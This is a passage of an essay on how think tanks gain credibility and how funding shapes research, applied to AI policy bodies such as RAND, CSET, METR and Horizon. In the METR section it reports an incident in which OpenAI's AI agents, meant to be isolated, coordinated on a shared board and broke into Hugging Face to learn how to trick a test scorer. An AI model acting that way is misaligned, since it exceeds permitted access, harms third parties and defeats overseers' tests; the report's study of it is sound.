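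Brookings later reversed this policy. Gordon died, the endowment shrank, and newer organizations such as Heritage were attracting attention and corporate money. Brookings hired a full-time public relations officer, told its researchers to write opinion pieces for newspapers and magazines, promoted its findings in two of its own publications, and invited Washington journalists to weekly lunchtime lectures. Forty years after Hess missed his broadcast, Brookings fellows appeared on the PBS NewsHour more often than experts from any other policy group.

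Brookings also came to consider public writing when hiring staff. Alice Rivlin, an economist there, told Medvetz in 2004 that the institution would look for a really good book or a series of "not-too-academic journal articles", and that some newspaper pieces would be a plus. Brookings kept up its scholarship, and most of its experts still had doctorates, but it now drew authority from press attention as well.

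Medvetz attributes the reversal mainly to competition, and the order of events fits that explanation. But Gordon's death and the weaker endowment might have changed Brookings even if Heritage had never existed. The case also doesn't show whether academics thought less of Brookings afterwards, so it is better evidence that press attention had become valuable than that seeking it hurt Brookings's academic standing.

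### The cost of depending on four fields

Academics can enforce their own standards to some degree, because they review one another's papers and decide whom to hire. Medvetz told Bruckner (2015), in *The Think Tank Scholar*, that think tanks have no filter as powerful as peer review. Most also depend on outside funding. A think tank that waited for three outside scholars to approve everything it published might produce better work, but it would publish too late for some votes, and reporters and donors could turn to a faster rival.

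Medvetz considers independent thinking the exception at think tanks, even at those that let their experts disagree in public. He argued that the experts may disagree about the answer to a question whose framing was settled before they arrived. He compared them to expert witnesses hired by opposing sides in a trial, whose testimony cancels out. He concluded in his 2012 book, in a passage On Think Tanks quotes, that a think tank's need for recognition, funding and media coverage limits its ability to question the unspoken premises of a debate.

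Success with one audience can also reduce an organization's standing with another. The book describes intellectual autonomy as "at loggerheads" with the other forms of credibility, because demonstrating it requires some indifference to money, politics and publicity. CJR gives the example of Charles Murray, who published *Losing Ground*, an attack on welfare programmes, in 1984 while at the Manhattan Institute. Academic social scientists derided its selective use of data, and even the Reagan administration found its proposals too extreme. The popular press still discussed it at length, and about a decade later Bill Clinton made welfare reform central to his re-election campaign.

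Murray's book seems to have had considerable influence despite having little academic credibility, so lacking that credibility doesn't always limit influence. Moving too close to academia is also risky. Lee Edwards, Heritage's historian, told Medvetz that AEI lost status in the 1980s partly because it wrote "big long studies" and had become more interested in debating issues than in having a point of view. Edwards worked for a rival, but his complaint shows which qualities people around Heritage thought Washington would reward.

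### How British researchers build credibility into reports

Tchilingirian's interviews with researchers from 29 British think tanks show how people manage these pressures while writing a report. The work starts with the organization's reputation, which the researchers often called its brand. The director of a centre-left think tank said that people expected it to defend the traditional welfare state and that it had a ready place in debates. A brand like this helps people place an organization, but it also makes the organization hard to change. One researcher wanted to study local arts funding, but her director at first thought the topic lay outside the think tank's aims, and she raised money for the project only after a promotion.

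Researchers at the more general advocacy think tanks often knew little about a subject when they began. They interviewed academics to find the main disputes and fill gaps, and some admitted to cherry-picking findings that suited their argument. An academic's name could also give a report more authority than its contents fully justified. One think tank published a report that credited its own researcher and a renowned professor of social policy as co-authors. The professor told Tchilingirian that he or she had "just" written one chapter and recognized no one in the acknowledgements.

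Civil servants provided a different kind of check, which researchers compared to peer review. One researcher had already consulted the academic literature, interest groups and an expert committee when a contact in the relevant department pointed out that European Union rules made a proposal impossible, a problem professors might never have noticed. Civil servants can confirm that a proposal is legal and practical, but that does not show it would work.

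Funders could be harder to handle. When a researcher at a centre-left think tank wrote that an allocation of money was inadequate, the accountancy firm paying for the study wanted the sentence to say that "some would say" it was inadequate. The researcher refused. Interviewees at more academic institutes described similar arguments with government departments, which kept demanding more evidence for conclusions they disliked. These accounts all come from the researchers, who had reason to remember the arguments they won.

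Tchilingirian draws on Medvetz but thinks he pays too much attention to think tanks and too little to everyone they deal with. On this view, a researcher's credibility comes from the network of academics, officials and funders they assemble, any of whom can bargain or walk away. A researcher who is only loosely attached to each group can use its authority without having to obey it. If so, an institute may be much more believable on one report than on the next, depending on whom it consulted.

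### Objections to Medvetz's account

It is hard to name an observation that would count against the theory, because almost any successful organization fits it once its success is known. Proponents can credit a think tank's success to academic capital if it is full of professors, or to political capital if it is full of former congressional aides.

Medvetz does make one claim that could be proved wrong. He treats having experts who combine several fields as the mark of a central position among think tanks. Yet Heritage, which he describes as dominant, is not at the centre when he maps think tanks by their staff's careers, because its largest group had worked only in government. The organizations at the centre include the Council on Foreign Relations and the Hudson Institute. He could reply that Heritage's staff learned the other roles on the job, or that an organization can combine specialists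 instead of hiring people who each combine several fields. Either may be true, but both replies make the theory harder to test.

The sample also contains no failures, because all the think tanks in it were already large and well known. A better test would follow organizations from their founding and check whether those with mixed capital survived longer or got more attention from officials than those with only one kind.

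In 2006 Medvetz set aside the question of whether think tanks affect policy, reasonably arguing that scholars first needed to know what think tanks are. Medvetz's later book makes the bolder claim that the growth of think tanks has pushed independent thinkers to the margins of public life. Testing this would require an estimate of how much influence those thinkers would otherwise have had. The example Medvetz gave Bruckner, a Berkeley sociologist's perceptive but little-read blog, is weak evidence, because most blogs have few readers for reasons unrelated to think tanks. The book also concludes that think tanks are influential, which insiders have good reason to like. Chafuen (2013), who had spent most of a career in the field, welcomed that conclusion in the Forbes column *Think Tanks In America* as "proof that I have not wasted my life".

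The account is therefore more useful for explaining how think tanks get a hearing than for explaining what happens afterwards.

### What AI policy organizations can draw on

AI policy organizations can draw authority from the same four fields. A university centre has academic capital, a former congressional aide brings political capital, and a good writer can get the press's attention. Some may also have staff who can build and test AI models, and close ties to the companies that own the most capable ones. These two assets matter much less to a think tank working on welfare or taxes.

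Like a doctorate, technical skill takes years to acquire and is hard to fake in front of other specialists. But a Senate aide can see that someone has a doctorate, and she probably can't tell a good test of an AI model from a bad one. She has to rely on the tester's reputation, and a job at a leading AI company is one of the easiest signs to recognize.

This makes the companies an unusually important source of standing. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that the founder and several researchers of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, came from the leading AI companies. Universities can't match the companies' computing power, and many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models. A tax policy institute can do much of its work from public statistics, but examining an unreleased model requires the developer's permission.

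The same ties give critics a reason to doubt an organization's independence. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled these ties in good faith, but the article concludes that they at least look like conflicts of interest. It also describes close links between researchers and a small circle of donors. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder. The article is more persuasive because its publisher belongs to the world it criticizes.

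Political capital has been scarcer, at least in the form of public support. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a later commentary in Transformer, argues that a technical community began warning about human extinction before it had built a broad coalition.

### Whether a reputation inside AI safety counts outside it

Many specialists in AI safety built their reputations in a community whose members already shared their concerns. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe it as an "epistemic community", a group with common values and common methods of producing knowledge. It grew from overlapping circles interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. They examine four activities that hold the community together: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety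 research, and prize competitions.

The authors illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, and follows debates on the forums. She then takes a job at an AI company and spends her free time reading papers that others in the community have posted. The same people have influenced her reading, her choice of career and her idea of good research. In 2022, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund sped up the community's growth by funding many of its projects. The fund collapsed with his company later that year, but the community continued.

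This community is, in one respect, closer to a true field than Medvetz's think tanks were. Ahmed said on *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, that it has its own philanthropies, think tanks and polling organizations. It also has training programmes, one of which, MATS, is almost as hard to get into as Harvard, according to Transformer. A community with its own donors, publications and training can set its own standards, which Washington think tanks found difficult, but outsiders don't have to accept those standards.

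David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded research on aligning AI with human values as "very fringe". Much of this research first appeared on LessWrong, a forum where discussion is quick and detailed but posts do not go through formal peer review. Its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits newcomers only once existing members trust their work, and a professional job in the field is not enough. University hiring committees may give no weight to membership, even if other members value it highly.

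Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) looked for signs of outside checking in ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. One person coded this small pilot sample, and papers can seldom cite their own replications, which usually come later. The result is still a reason for outsiders to ask who has checked the work.

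The wider research community is divided as well. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) judged that people working on AI had access to senior politicians and executives, were fairly united in some of their aims, and were unlikely to see their credibility change radically. But *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found only fragile links between research on AI safety and the largely separate field of AI ethics, which concentrates more on present harms such as discrimination. An official who consults researchers in both fields may hear different accounts of which dangers matter most, and a strong reputation in one field may carry little weight in the other.

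Politicians have been more receptive than many professors. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI going rogue?* that a speech to the European Parliament echoed a warning about extinction from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. In 2024 the European Commission appointed Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who speaks prominently about these risks, to chair one of the working groups on its code of practice for AI. His appointment is weaker evidence than it seems, because he already had academic capital as a famous scientist.

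Paul Christiano is a better example. He worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR grew, and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His reputation for technical work, much of it earned within the AI safety community, helped qualify him for public office. But this is one career, and his years at OpenAI may have counted as much as his standing among safety researchers.

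Ahmed and colleagues attribute the community's influence chiefly to its members' jobs across the technology industry, universities and policy organizations. Through these jobs, members can bring their ideas to decision makers without first persuading sceptical academics. Ahmed later pointed to the press as another route. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she estimated that about a fifth of the people on TIME magazine's recent lists of the most influential people in AI came from AI safety, which may lead readers to mistake a contested view for a consensus. Ahmed is a critic of the movement, and Heritage also placed people in influential jobs, but her account fits Medvetz's finding that experts can succeed in Washington without academic approval.

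Academic acceptance of AI safety has since grown. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that it had become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science and that universities had plenty of students for it. More of the work could now go through ordinary peer review, but researchers who expect dangerous AI within a few years are reluctant to wait for it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world".

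## How AI policy organizations fit the three models

Weaver's models separate think tanks by who sets the agenda, who pays, who works there and what they publish. The same criteria work reasonably well for most AI policy organizations, though several fit two models at once. Nonprofits that test AI companies' systems and fellowships that place experts in government offices are newer and fit the models badly.

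Mission statements help little in deciding which model an organization fits. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) presents itself as nonpartisan in *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, uses the same word in *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* for a course that looks at AI "through a market-oriented lens". Both claims may be true, since "nonpartisan" only means backing no party. But a neutral self-description can hide a think tank's leanings, as Gilroy acknowledged. An organization's products, and who decides what it works on, are better evidence.

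| Organization | Legal form or home | Main output | Nearest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Independent nonprofit | Commissioned and self-initiated studies | Contract research |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Georgetown University | Research reports | University without students |
| GovAI | Independent nonprofit, formerly at Oxford | Research papers, training | University without students |
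| IAPS | Project of the think tank Rethink Priorities | Research with policy proposals | University without students, partly advocacy |
| Future of Life Institute | 501(c)(3) charity | Campaigns, company ratings | Advocacy tank |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 501(c)(4) | Lobbying, policy papers | Advocacy tank |
| AI Now Institute | Independent institute, formerly at New York University | Reports on corporate power | Advocacy tank with academic roots |
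| R Street Institute | Independent nonprofit | Policy papers, courses | Advocacy tank |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Independent nonprofit | Policy papers, fellowships | Advocacy tank |
| METR | Independent nonprofit | Tests of AI models, investigations | None, but closest to contract research |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | 501(c)(3) charity | Trained staff for other organizations | None |

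### RAND and the contract model

*Think Tanks and Policy Advice in The US* (McGann, 2005) describes contract research in stricter terms than Weaver's criteria do. In its account, the agency owns the findings, the contract sets the schedule and the product, and researchers have limited freedom.

An AI study that the Defense Department ordered from RAND would face this model's usual tension between objectivity and the client's wishes. If officials were keen to buy a system for sorting satellite images, and RAND's engineers found that it often mistook farm machinery for tanks, the department could keep the report to itself. The engineers would also know that the same officials would decide on the next contract.

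But RAND also does AI research on its own initiative rather than for an agency, such as a 2024 study of how developers could stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. Philanthropic gifts have helped pay for such work. RAND's move toward this kind of funding began before the AI boom. *Think Tanks and Governance in the United States* quotes James Thomson, a former president of RAND, on its need for "a whole set of fund-raising functions" to involve more people.

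When RAND chooses the question and publishes the answer, it works much like Brookings. It then has to balance completeness against usefulness, and no client can suppress the result. Two RAND reports on AI can therefore belong to different models, so a reader has to check who commissioned each one.

### A university centre and two specialist institutes

CSET opened in 2019 as part of Georgetown's School of Foreign Service. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, became RAND's president three years later. Rich excluded university centres because professors write for journals, but CSET's researchers had a different job. Remco Zwetsloot, who helped launch CSET, says in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he ran a team there studying how the United States could get the scientists and engineers it needed to lead in AI, especially in government.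 An official might ask that question, and it takes American leadership as the goal, the sort of settled premise that Medvetz says think tanks rarely challenge.

Zwetsloot also recruited staff for CSET, and had trouble finding people who knew both AI and government. Technical experts without policy experience were risky to hire, so it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. Weaver's typology separates academic credentials from political ones and has no obvious place for an engineer who has neither a scholarly reputation nor connections in Congress. In AI policy, the tension between completeness and usefulness begins with hiring. Former officials may write a report that a committee can use at once but miss a technical flaw in it. Engineers might find that flaw, but their report may be one the committee can't use.

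GovAI and IAPS fit what McGann calls the specialized academic think tank, which concentrates on one subject and has its own specialist funders and clients. GovAI developed at Oxford and became independent in 2021. It publishes research and trains people for careers in the field. IAPS emerged from Rethink Priorities' AI team in 2023 and is still not a separate legal entity. IAPS's *Governance* explains that Rethink Priorities is its fiscal sponsor, which provides its charitable status, runs its operations and holds it accountable through Rethink Priorities' board. A count of only independently incorporated nonprofits, as strict definitions imply, could therefore miss IAPS, even though the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS)* listed it as active in July 2026.

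Like Brookings, both should struggle to be thorough and timely at once, and AI makes this harder because developers may have replaced the models a study describes by the time it is published. Specialists also have a problem that Weaver's tensions do not cover. Brookings can move its economists from welfare to trade if officials lose interest in welfare, but an institute devoted to AI has a stake in people still thinking AI is important. A sceptic can raise this against any warning the institute issues, however good the evidence.

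IAPS also shows how a research institute can become an advocate on particular questions. In one featured paper, it argues that the US government needs a strategy for remote access to advanced computing power, since someone who can't legally buy a restricted chip might still rent time on one over the internet. It then proposes a policy. In Pielke's terms this is issue advocacy, even though IAPS declares no ideology and aims its work at policymakers and industry leaders generally.

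McGann splits Weaver's advocacy tank into two types, which helps describe such cases. "Advocacy" think tanks, such as Cato, promote a cause or ideology, while "policy enterprises", such as Heritage, package ideas for busy officials and run on tight production schedules like a newspaper. An organization can do either without the other. IAPS writes for officials, as a policy enterprise does, but its proposals do not follow from a declared ideology. The tension between holding firm values and looking objective should therefore affect it less than it affects Heritage, at least until people associate IAPS with one side of the AI debate.

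### Advocates for and against stricter rules

Other organizations openly advocate for the changes they want. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, is best known for a March 2023 open letter whose signatories asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which former congressman Brad Carson co-founded, lobbies in Washington for safeguards on AI.

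The two differ in tax status, which affects how much they can lobby. The Future of Life Institute is a 501(c)(3) charity, so lobbying can't make up a substantial part of its work. Americans for Responsible Innovation is a 501(c)(4), a nonprofit that can lobby freely but can't offer its donors the same tax deduction. In Gilroy's example, the deduction means that a $1,000 gift to a 501(c)(3) think tank costs a donor who pays tax at 35 percent only $650. Of the 276 Washington think tanks in his database, 188 were 501(c)(3)s and just 11 were 501(c)(4)s, though he could not identify the status of the other 77. An AI organization that gives up the deduction at least makes clear that it intends to lobby.

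Holding firm values makes it harder for these advocates to look objective, especially when they also publish assessments. The Future of Life Institute, for example, publishes an index in which outside experts grade AI companies on safety. Using outsiders is a sensible precaution, and the experts may grade fairly, but a company with a poor grade can reply that the institute was already campaigning for rules against it. Weaver's warning about mixing models applies here too.

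The AI Now Institute mixes scholarship and advocacy in another way. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded it at New York University in 2017, and its reports focus on the power that a few large companies hold over AI. The institute openly argues for limiting those companies, so it has to satisfy both scholars who expect it to follow the evidence and supporters who expect it to keep opposing the companies. If its researchers found that a large company's hiring software had reduced discrimination, publishing the finding would please the scholars but might dismay the supporters.

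R Street, which split from the conservative Heartland Institute in 2012, approaches AI from the opposite direction. In 2026 it ran its second six-week fellowship for congressional policy staff, who learn about R Street's own research on subjects from cybersecurity to energy. Common themes include the benefits of competition and the danger of government "picking winners and losers". R Street states its outlook before anyone applies, so participants know what to expect. But an aide who doubts that markets will deal with AI's risks may not apply, and the course may mostly reach people who already agree with it, which is the drawback Weaver identified. The sessions are off the record, which probably makes discussion franker but prevents outsiders from checking how R Street presents the opposing case.

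The left-right labels researchers used for older think tanks fit some of these groups better than others. On Gilroy's test, R Street's support for free markets would make it conservative and AI Now's case for limiting large companies would make it liberal, which seems right. But the Humans First letter, which Trump supporters signed, would also count as liberal because it called for government approval of powerful AI models. IAPS would probably count as centrist or non-ideological, because none of the phrases Gilroy looked for are about catastrophic risks from AI. An official could regard concern about those risks as a strong ideological commitment, which the method would not detect.

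### METR and authority from access

METR's authority comes largely from seeing things inside AI companies that outsiders can't. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI, the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents had done and why. Wijk and Cotra worked for METR, and Greenblatt joined them on contract from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit.

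They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and questioned nine of its researchers. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated on a shared message board, and that about 700 of these had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be looking mainly for information about the test's automatic scorer, so they could trick it into passing them on tasks that were impossible to solve honestly.

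The investigators needed technical skill as well as access, and a think tank without engineers could not have checked whether OpenAI's transcripts were complete. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators noted in a draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI produced a broader one. They then tried to trace each of 100 randomly chosen messages to the agent that had sent it. From this they concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

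Wijk and colleagues were less sure of their reading of the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of words or word fragments. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. They caught these agents making errors, expected that they had missed others, and could not rule out that the model had misled them.

This differed from ordinary contract research in that METR accepted no payment, although it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and it published its findings. But OpenAI had several of a client's powers. It set the dates that the investigation could cover, asked for one of the seven questions on the agreed list, and could remove any non-public information from the report except the basic scope and terms of the work. The investigators could not stop a redaction, but they could tell readers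 that one had occurred. Their protection was a statement at the front of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. USAID's treatment of the South African study in 1995 shows why such a statement is useful.

METR is therefore likely to face the same tension as a contract researcher, except that it depends on companies for access rather than money. A company that dislikes an investigation can decline to invite METR back, just as an agency that dislikes a study can hire someone else next time. Wijk and colleagues worried that a harsh experience might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders. They admitted that this worry had affected "judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, but stood by their conclusions. People disagree about whether such an evaluator is independent enough, but this pressure would exist even if everyone involved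 acted in good faith.

METR is also an advocate on one subject. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes its proposal that AI companies systematically log their agents' misbehaviour and investigate the most serious cases, ideally through independent researchers. METR published the proposal on July 28, a day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. It wanted investigators to ask what had motivated the agents and how training had produced those motives. The agreement covered the agents' reasoning but excluded the question about training, so METR obtained less than it recommends even from a company that cooperated. The proposal would also create more demand for METR's own work, which doesn't make it wrong but leaves METR badly placed to persuade a sceptical legislator that such investigations are worth having.

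### Horizon and the supply of experts

The Horizon Institute for Public Service publishes career advice but no policy research of the kind that Weaver's models describe. It mainly prepares people for policy work. Zwetsloot co-founded it in 2022, after seeing at CSET how few programmes could help technical experts move into policy. McGann calls think tanks that support officials between government jobs "human resource tanks", but Horizon mostly works with people who have not yet held one of those jobs.

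Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes the program for the cohort starting work in 2027. Applicants choose an executive branch, Congress or think tank track. From January to March, accepted applicants train part-time, learning how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. In April and May they approach offices they want to join, while Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. They usually start in the summer. Junior fellows can join only think tanks and stay for six months, while other fellows stay for a year and may renew.

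Horizon pays salaries of $78,000 to junior fellows, $130,000 to fellows and at least $190,000 to a new senior grade. The host organization directs and supervises all their work. This reverses the contract model, in which the government pays and receives a report, because the host gets a full-time expert without paying the salary. Earlier fellows have worked at the State and Commerce Departments, for the Senate Commerce Committee and at think tanks including RAND, so a contract research organization can also have staff paid by a separate nonprofit.

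None of Weaver's tensions applies directly to an organization without a research programme. The nearest equivalent is the tension between neutrality and selection. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the Horizon Institute for Public Service takes no policy positions, gives its fellows none to promote, and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. Its rules for smaller career grants exclude lobbying and campaign work. But Horizon chooses whom to train and which technologies to cover, so it could stay silent on every bill and still fill offices with people who agree about which dangers are urgent. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* makes a similar complaint about Horizon's ties to effective altruism.

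The matching process gives some protection against this, because hosts interview the candidates and can turn them down. A committee chairman who thinks fears about AI are overblown need not take a fellow who has them. The protection is weaker when an office has no AI specialist, which is often why it wants a fellow, because its staff may be unable to tell a contested judgement about AI from a widely accepted one.

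A think tank's paper has the publisher's name on the cover, but when a Horizon fellow working as a senator's aide explains a bill in a meeting, nothing identifies Horizon as the source of the aide's salary. Horizon publishes the names of its fellows, so a journalist can trace the connection, but a busy legislator is unlikely to think of it at the time. Fellows may therefore be more persuasive than any report, and people may also be angrier if they learn of the connection later.

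Evidence of the programme's effects is thin. Horizon reports that over 90 percent of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs, but people who apply for a policy fellowship already want such jobs. For *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Founders Pledge tried to separate the programme's effect from this existing interest by interviewing current and former fellows, all of whom said that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service. Founders Pledge, which recommends Horizon to donors, did not compare the fellows with rejected applicants, and it acknowledged that it was too early to judge the effect on their careers with confidence.

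TechCongress made this kind of placement before Horizon did. Its *Where They're Serving* announces its 16th cohort, 15 technologists who joined House and Senate offices in 2026 to advise on AI, data privacy, energy and other subjects. Advocacy tanks have adopted similar methods. The Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank that works on technology, runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship and has hosted Horizon fellows. In 2026 it and Horizon jointly organized a workshop on AI policy. According to Harvard FAS's *Horizon Institute for Public Service and the Foundation for American Innovation AI* (2026), many past participants had gone on to programmes at one of the two organizations. The foundation's declared outlook makes it an advocacy tank, but it also supplies staff. The partnership gives Horizon evidence that it works with conservatives, though critics on the left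 could cite the workshop as evidence that it isn't neutral.

Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that fellowships are too small to meet the need and that the government should have AI expertise permanently on its own staff. If agencies and congressional offices followed that advice, they would have less need for Horizon and less need to trust outside organizations for a basic understanding of AI.

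## How funding affects research and its reputation

Donors pay the salaries of Horizon's fellows in Senate offices, and since 2023 journalists and critics have asked what those donors get in return. They have asked the same about donors to RAND, CSET and the nonprofits that test AI models. Money can affect a think tank's research and reputation in several ways, and evidence of one effect is often weak evidence of the others.

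### Four routes from money to reputation

Donors choose which organizations exist and can use grants to steer what those organizations study. Analysts may avoid findings that might offend a donor. Outsiders may discount the work because of who paid for it, whatever its quality.

Suppose a foundation worried about engineered viruses gives two biologists $4 million to start an institute. Even if the foundation never contacts them again, it has already changed the public debate, because the institute would not exist without its money. A year later the foundation offers a grant for work on AI models that help design viruses, and the institute drops a planned study of hospital infections. One of its analysts discovers that a safeguard the foundation has promoted doesn't work, and decides to write about something else. Meanwhile, a senator's aide sees the foundation's name on the institute's best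 paper and decides not to read it.

Only the analyst in this example is hiding anything. The biologists may believe everything they publish, and the paper the aide ignores may be excellent.

| Route | Evidence that would show it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Donors choose which organizations exist | What became of similar groups that a donor turned down, or of a field that a large donor left | A list of grants |
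| Grants steer topics | A change of agenda after a grant, which similar organizations without the grant did not make | Research on a subject the donor cares about |
| Analysts avoid findings that might offend | Altered drafts, cancelled projects, confidential accounts from staff | Agreement between donor and analyst |
| Outsiders discount the work | Readers trust the same paper less when it carries a different funder's name | Hostile press coverage of a funder |

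Self-censorship is the hardest of these to document, since a paper that nobody wrote leaves no trace.

### Nuclear weapons analysts and their donors

In the fullest study of these questions, *No such thing as a free donation?*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) examined whether funding helps explain why leading foreign policy think tanks so rarely challenge nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing attacks by threatening nuclear retaliation. They combined the top 40 think tanks in each of two categories of an international ranking for 2017, which gave them 53 organizations. They dropped seven that published too little about their donors and one that worked only on corruption. They then searched the donor lists of the remaining 45 for companies that make or maintain nuclear weapon systems and for governments that rely on deterrence.

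They report that all 45 think tanks had taken money from at least one such donor. Companies had given to 58 percent, governments to 91 percent, and both to 56 percent. Those percentages account for only about 42 think tanks, but nine of the 45 were part of such governments or formally linked to them, which may explain the difference.

The result is less striking than it sounds, because 39 governments qualified, including every member of NATO. A grant from Norway's foreign ministry for research on fisheries would have counted. Some of the donations were small, and the donor lists did not show which team inside a think tank received the money.

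In 2020 and 2021, Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed nine current or former think tank analysts and four people who had managed grants for donors. All but one or two of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves. One said that a director had cancelled a research project under pressure from its main funder, and that the researcher then resigned. Another had worked for a think tank that went bankrupt when its largest donor, a government under an ally's nuclear protection, suddenly withdrew. This interviewee was certain that the donor withdrew because the think tank had criticized deterrence.

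The grant managers' accounts are unusual because they come from funders. One manager, at a defence contractor, hoped that grants would make recipients think twice before contradicting the company's interests, and admitted caring little about the research itself. A former manager at a foreign ministry said the ministry's main deterrent was its ability to refuse future funding.

Interviews with thirteen people can show that these things happen, but not how often. Egeland and Pelopidas found some of the interviewees through others and did not intend the group to represent the whole sector. They also had no comparison group of think tanks without such donors. They claim only that their evidence makes the influence of funding plausible. In an earlier article on the same subject in Responsible Statecraft (2021), the Quincy Institute's online magazine, the researchers also acknowledged that they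 did not know how the industry's millions had influenced think tanks' work.

Egeland and Pelopidas concluded that donors seldom press analysts to change their conclusions. They thought "perspective filtering" mattered more, meaning that funding promotes some views and questions over others. A think tank that relies on contracts will spend most of its time on its clients' questions. An analyst who wants to question deterrence may find nobody willing to fund the work, so it never reaches the stage at which a donor could object.

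In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, one of only two large foundations that funded nuclear policy research, announced that it would stop. If funding determines which organizations survive, critical work should have shrunk after MacArthur left, while work that contractors and governments support should have held up better. Comparing publication and staff counts from before and after would test this, and would give stronger evidence than any donor list.

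### Pressure or agreement

Donors and analysts often agree because donors look for analysts who already share their views. Research on books that doubt environmental problems shows how difficult it is to distinguish this selection from pressure from donors.

In 2008 Jacques, Dunlap and Freeman published a study of 141 English-language books from 1972 to 2005 that denied or played down problems such as climate change and species loss. They found that 130 of the books (92 percent) had an author affiliated with a conservative think tank, were published by one, or both. They also searched the websites of 50 conservative think tanks with an interest in the environment and found similar material on 45 of them. A later study by Dunlap and Jacques, described in RenewEconomy's *Most climate denial books linked to conservative think tanks*, linked about four in five of more than 100 books denying climate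 change to such think tanks.

The 141 books represented far fewer than 141 independent opinions. But Jacques and colleagues did not measure the effect of money, because they counted affiliations and did not trace donations to particular books. They also took their list of think tanks from Heritage's website and counted a think tank as sceptical if they found even one sceptical item. Many of the writers may have held their views before any think tank took them on. Jacques and colleagues observe that conservative think tanks, which employed few natural scientists, quickly formed ties with the small number of academics who agreed with them. The think tanks did not need to press these academics to change their minds, and could offer them a publisher and an audience.

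Donors may pressure analysts to change their conclusions or fund analysts who already agree with them. An institute's donor list and accounts can look the same in both cases, but a change in funding should have different effects. If donors were pressuring an analyst, her conclusions should shift when she moves to an institute with other donors. If they chose her for her views, she will keep writing the same things, and an institute that loses its donors will shrink.

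Heritage may provide a test of whether conviction or pressure from funders better explains analysts' positions. Egeland and Pelopidas describe it as funded by Raytheon, a company developing a nuclear-armed missile, and cite its analysts' consistent support for modernizing the whole American arsenal. Heritage has since decided to refuse money from the defence industry, according to the Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* (2025). If its analysts keep the same position without that money, conviction is the better explanation.

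When donors fund sincere analysts who hold one view but not those who hold another, the research as a whole can be lopsided even though no one is dishonest. Readers will not discover this by checking a single paper for bias. Reading ten more papers from the same group may mislead them further, because ten experts will seem to have confirmed the favoured view independently.

### What donor lists leave out

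The Quincy Institute is a think tank that campaigns against what it calls an overly militarized American foreign policy. For a 2025 brief, it added up the funding that 50 prominent American think tanks had reported over five years. Foreign governments had given them at least $110 million and large defence contractors at least $34.7 million. The US government had given $1.49 billion, but $1.4 billion of that went to RAND. Most think tanks report donations only as ranges, and the researchers used the bottom of each range, so the true sums are higher.

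The brief rated nine of the 50 think tanks as fully transparent and 23 as partly transparent, while 18 named no donors. *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (On Think Tanks, 2025), by one of the brief's authors, reports that 35 percent of the North American think tanks in an international survey disclosed their funding, compared with 67 percent in Asia and 58 percent in Africa. These figures cover only organizations that answered the survey.

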